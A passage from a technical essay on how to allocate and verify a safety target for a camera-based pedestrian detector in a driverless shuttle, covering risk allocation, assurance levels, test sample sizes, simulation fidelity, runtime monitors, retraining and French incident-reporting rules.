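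The experience also has to be with the same model on similar streets, and somebody has to notice the misses. In the shuttle's figures, 60% of missed pedestrians avoid the collision, and most of them will probably never report the incident. Gava advises against sensors that supply AI-computed output without raw data, because the recordings might then not show the triggering condition. For example, a log of only the detector's output would not show the man crouching at the crossing.

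### How much the expert judgement matters

Several figures in the allocation rest on judgement alone, such as the equal fifths for the hazardous situations, the 40% for perception, and the three quarters for insufficiencies, but they have a limited effect. If the experts had given perception 30% of HS-1 instead of 40%, the camera alone could miss 1.1×10⁻⁹ of pedestrians instead of 1.5×10⁻⁹. With 60%, it could miss 2.3×10⁻⁹.

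Even if the makers gave the detector the entire allowance left for the electronics, 1×10⁻⁷ fatal collisions per hour, and left nothing for the brakes or any other function, it could miss only one pedestrian in 40 million encounters. That limit is 1×10⁻⁷ ÷ 4, based on ten encounters per hour and a 0.4 chance that a miss ends in a collision. So no division of the target could justify relying on a lone camera that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

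The scanner's credit can be 100 or 10,000, depending on how much one believes the two sensors overlap. An assessor with little time should examine this figure first, then the chance that pedestrians avoid the collision, and the 40% last.

### A share fitted to the result

A team can also change these figures after it has seen how the model performs. Suppose the shuttle has the scanner, so the camera is allowed to miss 1.5×10⁻⁷ of pedestrians, but in the final test it misses 1×10⁻⁵, about 67 times the limit. The team then revises five figures in the allocation.

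| Figure | Before the test | After the test | Camera's limit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-1's share of the permitted collisions | 20% | 40% | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| Perception's share of HS-1 | 40% | 80% | 6×10⁻⁷ |
| Part of that for insufficiencies | 75% | 90% | 7.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that the pedestrian does not avoid the collision | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.44×10⁻⁶ |
| Camera misses that the scanner also misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.44×10⁻⁵ |

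The detector now passes, and the shares still add up because the team has reduced those of the other functions and situations. A reasonable expert might have chosen any one of the new figures at the start, so someone checking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

The project's history might show what justifies the share given to the AI. Gava recommends that every organisation involved record its decisions and the alternatives it considered. He adds that result-oriented companies tend to neglect this because they value finished documents more than past reasoning. Hussain and colleagues require makers to document each iteration and the event that led to it. With these records, an assessor can compare the date of every change with the date of the test, and should ask for an explanation if five changes followed a failed test and all favoured the detector.

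The assessor can also look at where the allowance was reduced. In the example, the other four hazardous situations lose a quarter of their permitted collisions, and the functions that decide on and carry out the braking lose a third of theirs under HS-1. If nobody has checked that the stricter limits can be met, the team probably considered only the detector when setting them.

Revising an allocation is a normal part of design, and a test result is sometimes a good reason to do it. If the makers lower the shuttle's speed so that pedestrians have more time to react, the change from 0.4 to 0.2 reflects a real change in how the shuttle operates. If the speed is the same and only the number has changed, they need new observations of pedestrian behavior. Douchain and Arbaretier require an impact analysis whenever the assumptions or requirements for the AI change. It would also help to settle the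 allocation before the final test and to repeat the test on new data after any revision.

A short audit could easily miss all this. Marliere and colleagues give a plan in which a lead auditor and a management systems expert spend three to four days on the main audit. Neither job title suggests experience with machine learning, and both people would have to know to read the history of the allocation.

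### Why software usually has no failure rate

The usual way to divide a safety target among components treats hardware and software differently. Gava describes how this works in aviation under the standard ARP4754. Engineers start from a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic situation and draw fault trees to find the smallest combinations of hardware failures and software errors that could cause it. They then work back from the limit to a permitted failure rate for each piece of hardware. Each piece of software instead gets a Development Assurance Level (DAL), from A (the most demanding) to E, which determines how rigorously the developers have to work. DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, states that a level does not imply a failure rate.

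There are three main reasons for this difference. Identical hardware units wear out or break at different times, so engineers can count failures across many units, but every copy of a program contains the same faults. Programmers correct the dangerous faults they find, so past errors are weak evidence about the new version. The permitted failure rates are also usually too low for any test to measure.

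The argument about identical copies does not rule out a failure rate for the detector, even though every shuttle has the same model. Conditions on the street vary, so in a given domain of use there is a rate at which the model encounters situations it gets wrong. The same is true of conventional software.

The argument about corrections is much weaker for a trained model. It has no faulty line of code to correct, and a retrained version will also make errors, probably enough to estimate an error rate. If a model misses 20 out of 100,000 representative pedestrians, its true miss rate is likely to be between 12 and 31 per 100,000. A programmer who knew of 20 comparable faults in ordinary braking software would correct them, which would leave no known faults from which to estimate a rate.

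Engineers can measure a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 by counting misses, but not a rate of 1 in 670 million. Whether the detector's requirement can practically be stated as a miss rate therefore depends on how much of the safety performance the makers assign to it. Adding a second sensor makes the detector's requirement easier to meet and to test.

### The case for a rate

Only EPSF's form, a maximum probability for each dangerous wrong output, links directly to the accident target. The developers can use it to see how good the model has to be, and the makers can use it to compare a better detector with a slower shuttle.

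A rate can also be useful when nobody can confirm it. With one camera, the fleet of 100 shuttles is allowed to miss about one pedestrian in 130 years. A single confirmed miss in the first year would be strong evidence that the shuttle does not meet the limit, and would give the operator a reason to act. If the requirement were only to develop the detector carefully, the same miss would not show whether it had been met.

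Arbaretier and colleagues, in PRISSMA's white paper, consider it illusory to expect an "exact" proof of safety indicators, at least in absolute terms. They argue that the number of possible situations is infinite, because the environment keeps producing new scenarios. They add that some methods can deal with this, but only under assumptions that are very restrictive compared with reality and that engineers have to prove case by case.

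The first reason is the easier one to answer, because engineers can establish a statistical limit without testing every possible pedestrian, just as pollsters can estimate opinion without asking everyone. The second is harder. A poll works if the sample resembles the population, and nobody can be sure that the test pedestrians resemble those the shuttle will meet over the next ten years. A slightly unrepresentative sample may not matter much at a limit of 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion, one rare posture missing from the test could account for most of the real misses.

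### Integrity and assurance levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function in constant use, SIL 2 corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 to a tenth of that. These limits apply to random hardware failures, and for each level the standard also prescribes methods for preventing systematic faults. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, from ASIL A to ASIL D.

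Assessors know how to check levels, and developers can work to them before any test data exist. The methods can also prevent errors that no test would reveal. They suit the conventional software around the model, such as the code that crops the picture, runs the calculation and passes the marks to the driving software.

The development practices used for critical software offer less support for the trained parameters. Developers trace the code to written requirements and make sure that their tests exercise every part of it. But a typical neural network carries out almost the same operations on every picture, so a single picture can exercise nearly all of its code. Two detectors developed to the same level of rigor could also have very different miss rates.

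Deriving a level for the detector from its permitted error rate would not be straightforward either. Perception's allowance for insufficiencies, 3×10⁻⁷ per hour, falls within SIL 2. If the engineers count only errors made when a pedestrian is in the path, the same allowance is 1.5×10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls within SIL 3. The required rigour would depend on how the engineers count errors, which makes no difference to the shuttle.

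Standards bodies have tried to adapt the levels to machine learning. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex that describes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and adjusts that standard's system and software parts. It also has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. In aviation, the EU's safety agency EASA has proposed "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a process standard for aircraft. ISO and IEC took up the problem for all industries with a technical specification, TS 22440.

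Gava describes a hybrid approach from DGA, the French defence procurement agency. Analysts rate each hazard on a five-level scale, according to its severity and how well the user can control the situation. Each level sets thresholds for the AI's own performance measures, such as its false negative rate. This would give developers numbers they can test and assessors a familiar scale.

But the thresholds have no values yet, and Gava leaves setting them to research projects. A fixed threshold for each level would also not account for how busy the street is, even though the detector's limit depends on it.

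### Components with no required level

ISO 26262 rates some hazards "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary quality management is enough and no safety level is required. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that engineers often misread this rating to mean that the component has nothing to do with safety, and so do not look for functional insufficiencies.

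Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception model helps determine whether the road is suitable. If a model error activates the function on an unsuitable road, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. In the analysis of failures, they rated this unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. In the analysis of insufficiencies, they found a hazard with severity S2 (serious injuries, survival probable) and controllability C2. They identified a learning problem in the model as a possible cause, and added a requirement to confirm with diverse sensing methods that the car is where the function may be used.

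The two results are compatible because the analyses use different factors. According to the reproduced ISO 26262 table, S2 and C2 give QM only in the two lowest exposure classes. The hazard would be ASIL A in the next class and ASIL B in the highest. ISO 21448, the standard for insufficiencies, does not use exposure to decide which hazards need further assessment. A hazard can therefore be rated QM under ISO 26262 because the situation is rare, and still need further assessment under ISO 21448. A low exposure class is doubtful anyway for a permanent weakness in a model, as the shuttle's low-sun case shows.

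Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk in their example exceeds the acceptance criterion; they did not measure it. The example therefore shows that a QM rating does not rule out a hazard from insufficiencies, but not how serious such hazards are in practice. An engineer who knows ISO 21448 well would probably have expected that such hazards can remain despite a QM rating, but people in a hurry do overlook this.

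Suppose the shuttle has a small additional model that classifies from the camera picture whether the sun is too low for normal speed. It does not control the brakes, so the analysts might give it no integrity level. But if it wrongly classifies the conditions as good, the shuttle keeps its normal speed in the light where the detector is most likely to miss people. An engineer who selected components for the allocation by their integrity level would leave this model out, although it needs its own entry in the hazard tables and its own share.

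### Requirements on means

STRMTG treats the permitted "rate" of insufficiencies as only a convenient name for requirements on analyses, verification and tests. Arbaretier and colleagues take a similar position because they do not expect exact proof. They want manufacturers to show that they carried out activities that support safety in their organisation, quality management, use of standards and methods, and dependability work. Auditors then check compliance with these "requirements on means".

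The cleaning script that deletes overexposed pictures shows why this can work. If the test pictures went through the same script as the training pictures, the detector could have a very low miss rate in the test because hardly any of the pictures would show low sun. Someone checking how the team prepared its data could find the script in an afternoon. Requiring a second person to review every automatic deletion might prevent the problem.

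Douchain and Arbaretier point out, however, that auditors examine only a sample of the available information, so finding no violation creates a presumption of compliance but does not prove it. The first stage of their approval audit checks only that the necessary documents exist, and the second checks whether people follow them.

A more basic problem is that nobody has established which activities are enough for which rate. The shuttle's makers are supposed to choose analyses and tests that are sufficient for 3×10⁻⁷ insufficiencies per hour. They should presumably be able to do less for a rate of 3×10⁻⁶, but the French guide does not explain how much less. Without a link between the rate and the activities, the rate could have no influence on the work.

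For the shuttle, it seems best to use each form of requirement where it works. The makers could set a maximum miss rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ per encounter for the camera detector, with the scanner as a second defence, and record the evidence for the credit given to the scanner alongside that rate. The computer and the conventional code that run the detector would get an ordinary integrity level. Requirements on means would cover the data, for example who defines a pedestrian, who checks the labels and who may delete pictures.

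The forms should not substitute for each other, though. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000, it is still 67 times over its limit, however carefully the team worked. The makers would have to retrain it, add another sensor or slow the shuttle down.

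## How can the AI be shown to meet its share?

The shuttle's camera detector may miss at most 1.5×10⁻⁵, 1.5×10⁻⁷ or 1.5×10⁻⁹ of the pedestrians it encounters, depending on how much the laser scanner contributes. The obvious test is to drive past pedestrians and count the misses. How long this takes depends on which limit applies.

### How many encounters a test needs

If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After about 3/p encounters without a miss, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than p.

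| Second detector | Limit for the camera | Encounters without a miss | Time for 100 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner that misses 1 in 10,000, independently of the camera | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 200,000 | Two weeks |
| Scanner that misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses | 1.5×10⁻⁷ | 20 million | 4 years |
| None | 1.5×10⁻⁹ | 2 billion | 400 years |

The last column assumes five million encounters a year for the whole fleet, but the makers will have far fewer shuttles before approval. Ten test vehicles running the same hours would need about five months for the first row and 40 years for the second.

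In 2023, EPSF listed as an open question how many tests are statistically significant for a given safety target. The 3/p rule gives the number for the simplest case, in which there are no misses. The engineers need about 4.7/p encounters if there is one miss and 6.3/p if there are two. For the first row, that means 316,000 and 420,000 encounters.

A detector that only just meets its limit has a 5% chance of passing such a test, which requires 200,000 encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate is half the limit, the chance is 22%, and at a tenth of the limit it is 74%. The makers therefore need a detector that is clearly better than the requirement, or a longer test. They should also fix the test's length in advance, because a team that stops whenever the count looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

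The scanner makes the camera's test 10,000 times shorter, but it moves much of the testing to the scanner itself. Showing that the scanner fails in at most 1 in 10,000 camera misses requires 30,000 such misses, and a camera that just meets its limit of 1.5×10⁻⁵ would take 2 billion encounters to produce them. A claim of 1 in 100 requires only 300 misses, but at a camera miss rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ these also take 2 billion encounters. The engineers save time only if they can provoke camera misses, for example by staging people in odd postures against a low sun, and if the provoked misses resemble the ones in service.

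### Why video frames do not count as trials

A camera that takes ten pictures per second produces 200,000 pictures in less than six hours, but these are not 200,000 independent trials, because the results for successive pictures of the same person are strongly correlated.

Suppose the 200,000 pictures come from 2,500 encounters with 80 pictures each, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them. Counted as pictures, this would support a miss rate of 1.5×10⁻⁵. Counted as encounters, it supports only 3/2,500, or about 1 in 830. Survey statisticians use a formula for cases in between:

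effective number of trials = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of pictures, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. If ρ is 0.9, the 200,000 pictures provide about as much evidence as 2,800 independent trials.

Encounters can also be correlated. Thirty schoolchildren who cross together in the same yellow vests provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials, and the same commuters may use the crossing every evening. The test should therefore cover many streets, seasons and times of day.

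Because the model is deterministic, running the same simulated scene a thousand times gives no more evidence about the detector than running it once. To learn more, the engineers have to change the scene. Marliere and colleagues require a simulation platform to return the same result each time it runs a scenario, but this is a check on the platform.

### Testing the hard scenes more often

Random driving consists mostly of easy encounters. The engineers can instead test difficult scenes more often than they occur in real driving, then weight each result by that scene's real frequency, as Dong and colleagues do for the cells of their input space.

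Suppose 1% of encounters happen in low sun. The engineers collect 10,000 of these and find two misses, so the miss rate in low sun is at most 6.3×10⁻⁴ and contributes at most 6.3×10⁻⁶ to the overall rate. Ordinary driving would have taken a million encounters to provide the same evidence.

But the other 99% of encounters can now contribute at most 8.7×10⁻⁶, and confirming this takes about 340,000 encounters without a miss, so the total is more than the original 200,000. Weighting exposes a known weakness with few encounters, but it shortens the whole test only if there is some other reason to trust the detector in ordinary conditions. The weights also have to be right. If low sun accounts for 3% of encounters on the actual route, its possible contribution rises to 1.9×10⁻⁵, which alone exceeds the limit.

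PRISSMA builds its scenarios in three steps. A functional scenario describes a general situation, a logical scenario adds ranges for speeds, positions and weather, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. In one PRISSMA demonstration scenario, the test vehicle has a green light at a junction, and a waiting truck hides a cyclist who rides out without giving way. Ten parameters with five values each produce nearly ten million concrete scenarios, so nobody can run them all.

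Marliere and colleagues want makers to document which ranges they covered and how densely. This helps find gaps, but a coverage rate doesn't measure the miss rate. A detector that passes 990 of 1,000 scenes might do much better or worse on the street, depending on how often each scene occurs there. Arbaretier and colleagues concede that a scenario taken from an accident may not represent real conditions, and that the project did not settle what counts as "sufficient" or when to stop testing.

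### Track, simulation and street

PRISSMA's evaluation has four stages:

1. Define the service, its domain, the sensors, the scenarios, the recordings and the pass criteria.
2. Test the vehicle on a closed track that resembles the route.
3. Test it in simulation, including scenes that would be too dangerous on a track.
4. Test it on the real route, partly with virtual objects added to the sensor data.

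Arbaretier and colleagues recommend a further evaluation of how the operator will keep the system safe in service. In the first stage, the manufacturer or its customer describes the domain and the sensors, but the evaluation team proposes the scenarios, measures and thresholds. This should make it harder to choose a test that the detector is known to pass.

The project worried that developers might train a model to do well in the official approval tests, so it proposed track tests in which pedestrians of different appearance cross at pseudo-random moments and some runs use a dirty camera. On a track, engineers can measure how late a mark appears and how far the shuttle then travels. But they can't do nearly enough runs to show a low miss rate, since 300 runs without a miss support a claim no stronger than 1 miss in 100. Arbaretier and colleagues accept that limited samples do not always allow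 statistically significant conclusions.

Simulation removes the limit on the number of tests, but its results apply to the street only if simulated images affect the detector as real ones do. PRISSMA ran five simulation experiments with digital versions of five test sites and three types of vehicle. Some systems performed exceptionally well in the digital environment but failed in the real one. For perception models, the project prioritizes realistic shadows, reflections, materials and changing light. If a simulated sun brightened the sky but scattered no light inside the lens, the detector would find the crouching man much too easily.

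Engineers can measure a simulation's fidelity by running the same scenes in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. Suppose they do this 300 times and never find a case in which the simulated detector marks the pedestrian and the real one does not. They can then be 95% confident that such cases make up at most 1% of encounters. The real miss rate could still be up to one percentage point higher than the simulated one, so even two billion simulated encounters without a miss would only support a claim that the real rate is below about 1 in 100. Simulation is therefore much better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. When a simulation reveals a failure, engineers can restage the scene on the track.

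For the street tests, Valeo provided a modified Range Rover Evoque, which drove a 2.5-kilometre route between three Paris railway stations with a safety driver on board. Roadside laser scanners and thermal cameras recorded the tests, and staff had to sort the videos by hand, which took a long time. The experiment only partly reached the trial-run phase.

The evaluators treated the car as a black box, so they could see whether it yielded, but not whether the detector, the tracking or the braking decision was at fault when it didn't. To test whether the detector meets its own share, the shuttle's engineers need a log of its detections and an independent record of who was on the crossing.

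This reference record also has errors. If a roadside camera faces the same sun as the shuttle, both may miss the man, and the engineers will record the crossing as empty. If the reference finds only half of the people the detector misses, the detector will appear to miss half as many people as it does. A thermal camera is a sensible reference because it does not depend on visible light, but people would still have to check some of its recordings.

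### Earlier versions and monitors

The makers may already have evidence from an older version of the detector. Suppose it had ten million encounters on similar streets without a miss. If all of them count, the makers have half of the 20 million they need. If the new version differs so much that they count each old encounter as only a tenth of a new one, they still need 19 million more. The right discount depends on what changed in the training and on how similar the streets are, and the old data cannot determine it, so an assessor should see the result with several discounts.

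A runtime monitor can also help by slowing the shuttle when it recognises conditions in which the detector is weak. Suppose 90% of the detector's misses happen in low sun, and the monitor recognises low sun early enough to prevent a collision in 95% of these cases. The misses that can still cause a collision are the 10% that happen in other conditions and the 4.5% that happen in low sun the monitor doesn't recognise in time, so the risk falls by a factor of about seven. A perfect low-sun monitor could reduce the risk only tenfold, because it would not affect the misses in other conditions.

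The monitor needs its own test in the same glare that makes the detector fail, because the two may fail together if they rely on the same camera picture. EPSF raises the question of whether a system could reliably judge for itself that it is in its normal operating conditions, such as sufficient light. In PRISSMA's experience, automatically detecting that a system has left its design domain was still at the prototype stage in 2024.

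### What EPSF requires

EPSF's four requirements are for rail, but they fit the shuttle well:

- The makers determine and demonstrate a level of correctness for each output, within a stated domain of use.
- A monitoring process maintains that level over time.
- After an incident, investigators can reproduce what the model did.
- The people who analyse or use its outputs have the skills and tools to question them.

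For the shuttle's detector, the first requirement covers false marks as well as misses. EPSF wants the makers to explain how they built the validation data, how it relates to the training data, and why they chose their measure.

Both sets of data have to represent the domain of use. EPSF asks how to demonstrate this but does not answer the question. A practical start is to compare the data with recordings from the route, looking at combinations of attributes as well as single ones, because a data set with 1,000 pictures of low sun and 1,000 of crouching people may not contain any of a person crouching in low sun.

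#### Frozen learning and recorded inputs

To reproduce an event, investigators need the model in the state it was in at the time. EPSF therefore requires, "at this stage", that learning stop before the system enters service, although it also asks whether this is necessary and sufficient. For replay, it is not quite sufficient, because the shuttle's tracking software also uses earlier pictures, and a replay that starts without them can end differently. Nor is it strictly necessary, because a system that kept learning but stored every change could in principle be replayed too. The stronger reason to freeze the model is that testing it over 200,000 encounters with one set of parameters shows little about how it will perform once those parameters change.

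Investigators also need the inputs. EPSF wants a robust recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that keeps the inputs for long enough, and it asks the makers to justify where in the processing they record. If the software crops a person out of the picture and the recorder stores only what reaches the model, investigators can reproduce the miss but can't see the part that was cropped out. Raw camera data would include that part, but it would take up more space, and investigators would also need the same version of the cropping software to reproduce the miss.

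#### Stale training data

According to EPSF, the demonstrated level is valid only as long as the training data still match what the model receives. On the shuttle's route, a new kind of delivery tricycle or a row of felled trees might cause a mismatch. EPSF leaves open whether such changes can be monitored continuously and whether the certification needs periodic review.

Counting misses regularly is a weak check by itself. If the operator examines 10,000 encounters each month and finds no miss, the rate could still be 1 in 3,300, which is 20 times the loosest of the shuttle's three limits. The operator would do better to look for changes in the inputs as well, such as the brightness of the pictures or the share of pedestrians using something with wheels. A month with unusual inputs shows where to test the detector again, though it does not prove that the detector has become worse.

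### Reporting events in service

French operators have to report safety events to the authorities. Maisonobe (2026), in *Traitement des événements intéressant la sécurité des STRA*, a guide from STRMTG, sets the deadlines:

| Event | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Somebody is hurt, or there is major damage | Telephones within an hour, writes within 24 hours, sends a full report within two months |
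| Another safety event, such as leaving the domain of use | Writes within four days; sends a full report if the prefect asks for one |
| An automatic safety stop or emergency manoeuvre without harm | Records it for the national database |
| Any event that may call the design into question | Also writes to STRMTG, the designer and the organiser of the service within 24 hours |

A full report includes the software versions involved. If an event calls the design into question, the designer has to take any necessary measures, update the design file and inform other operators of the same system. Other towns should therefore learn of a weakness that one town discovers, which matters when every shuttle has the same detector.

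The scheme works best for dangers that the shuttle detects. When it brakes hard for a pedestrian, it logs an event automatically. When the detector misses the crouching man and he jumps aside, the shuttle neither brakes nor stops, and its log contains no event. The guide has categories for such a case, but operators only have to record events they know about. To find silent misses, an operator has to look for them, for example by running a larger, slower detector on the day's recordings and having people check every disagreement.

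*Description des événements intéressant la sécurité des STRA* (Maisonobe, 2026), a companion guide, specifies the entries in the national database. Rain, snow, fog and roadworks each have a yes-or-no field, but low sun is only an example of what an operator might write in a free-text field on visibility. Anyone who wants to count low-sun events across France will have to search for different wordings. A single yes-or-no field covers both failures and functional insufficiencies of the driving system, so the accompanying comment should make clear whether the camera was broken or working when the detector missed somebody.

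The guide's example of a roadside equipment malfunction is a camera that does not detect pedestrians on a crossing. If such a camera also provides the reference record against which the shuttle's detector is tested, the same malfunction casts doubt on the test results.

### What retraining or a new route reopens

*Exigences applicables aux systèmes de gestion de la sécurité en exploitation* (Sovignet, 2026), STRMTG's guide to safety management, requires the operator to assess the risks of any change to the system before making it, including the risks of the changeover itself. This rule covers changes of route. If a change alters the safety assessment, it is "substantial", and the operator has to suspend the service until an accredited body has reassessed the system and there is a new decision to open it. The interruption can be very short if the assessment is ready in advance.

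Retraining almost certainly alters it, because the old miss rate applies only to the old parameters. Different changes reopen different parts of the assessment:

| Change | What the shuttle's team has to review |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector, same route | Every row that names the detector, its miss rate, its false marks, and how often the scanner misses the same people |
| Same detector, new route | Encounters per hour, the mix of postures and light, the direction of each approach, and the limit per encounter |
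| New camera or new glass in front of it | Whether the training pictures still match, and the tests on the hardware in service |
| Higher speed | How early a mark has to appear, and the pedestrians' chance of escape |

For example, at 20 km/h the detector has to detect a pedestrian by the time the shuttle is about 8 metres away. At 30 km/h, with the same gentle braking and half a second to react, the required distance is nearly 16 metres. A detector that always first detected pedestrians at 10 metres would therefore pass at 20 km/h but fail at 30 km/h. If the engineers recorded the distance of each first detection, they can rescore the old test without driving again.

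Retraining is harder because a correction can introduce new errors. Arbaretier and colleagues say that engineers must be able to correct a model without changing its behaviour over the thousands of kilometres where it worked well, and that current methods cannot yet fully do this. They suggest finding the network layer and parameters that need correction. Engineers more often add images and retrain the model, which can change many parameters at once.

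Replaying old recordings helps engineers check a retrained model. Suppose the operator has kept recordings of a million encounters, in which the old version missed 20 people and the new one misses 10. The new version finds 12 of the 20 but misses two people whom the old one found. The total has halved, but if both of these people were lying on the road, the new version may have a weakness that the old one did not. The engineers should look at every case in which the two versions disagree. They should also keep some recordings out of the retraining, since a model can learn the encounters they use to check it.

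Updates may also come too quickly for the evidence to build up. Arbaretier and colleagues estimate that testing and approving each update can take six months to a year. If the shuttle gets a new detector every year, each version has only five million encounters in service. If it misses nothing, that supports a miss rate of 6×10⁻⁷, which is four times the limit for a camera with the weaker scanner credit. The makers would have to justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions, or update less often.

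### How a new hazard enters the register

Suppose the operator finds a recording in which the shuttle did not slow down as it approached a woman bending over a pushchair. A temporary barrier hid her legs, and she stepped back just in time. The team first replays the recording with the software version in service at the time, to confirm that the detector missed her. It then has to establish whether the cause was a hardware failure, an error in conventional software or the trained model.

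Marliere and colleagues also want the manufacturer to ask why its own process did not catch the problem. The requirements or the scenario library may have omitted the case. The simulation may have been too favourable, the measure unsuitable, or the criteria for a near miss too optimistic. These questions help stop the team from adding a few hundred pictures of pushchairs without closing the gap that produced the error.

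Sovignet requires the operator to use the results of event analyses to review the risk assessment. In this case the team adds a new cause under HS-1, "shuttle does not yield", in both hazard tables. The register entry links this cause to the recording, the new requirement and the next test. HS-1 keeps its share of the accident target, but the detector's measured miss rate now has to include people behind barriers.

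A new hazardous situation needs its own share of the target. For example, the shuttle might drive into a lane closed for roadworks, where people are working. If the five existing situations already use up the whole target, the team has to reduce some of their shares or keep the shuttle away from roadworks. The allocation is incomplete if the operator adds the new situation to the table and reopens the service without giving it a share.

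### What a fleet's crash rate can show

A fleet can have this problem and still have a good safety record. Suppose a company's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of kilometres, but several of them have driven into a construction closure without hitting anything.

The low crash rate is strong evidence about the service as a whole, and it doesn't conflict with the events at the closure. A crash rate excludes events without a crash, and a rare situation has little effect on an average. If the fleet drove one kilometre in 10,000 through construction closures and crashed there 100 times as often as elsewhere, its overall rate would rise by only about 1%.

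In the French scheme, entering a closed area would probably count as leaving the domain of use, or as another event that calls the design into question, even without a collision. A ban limited to the roads where the problem had appeared would fit the idea of a domain of use, since service could continue elsewhere. Such restrictions are especially important before a correction is available.

Even 400 million kilometres provide little evidence about the rarest accidents. Over that distance, STRMTG's corrected rate for urban public transport in France, 5.7×10⁻⁹ per kilometre, would allow two or three fatal accidents. A fleet with none could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 7.5×10⁻⁹, which is still higher than STRMTG's. Kilometres accumulated over several years are also driven by different versions of the software.

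Inferring one component's performance from a fleet's crash rate is even harder, because the other components and the people on the street prevent many of the collisions that component would otherwise cause. For example, a shuttle's camera might miss 1 pedestrian in 100,000, which is 67 times its limit, while the scanner misses 1 in 100 of those people. With ten encounters per hour and a 0.4 chance that a miss by both sensors ends in a fatal collision, these errors alone would cause 4×10⁻⁷ fatal collisions per hour, twice the target for the whole system. A fleet of 100 such shuttles would still have a two-in-three chance of running for two years without a fatal collision from this cause. In that case, the operator would need to count the camera's own misses to discover the problem.
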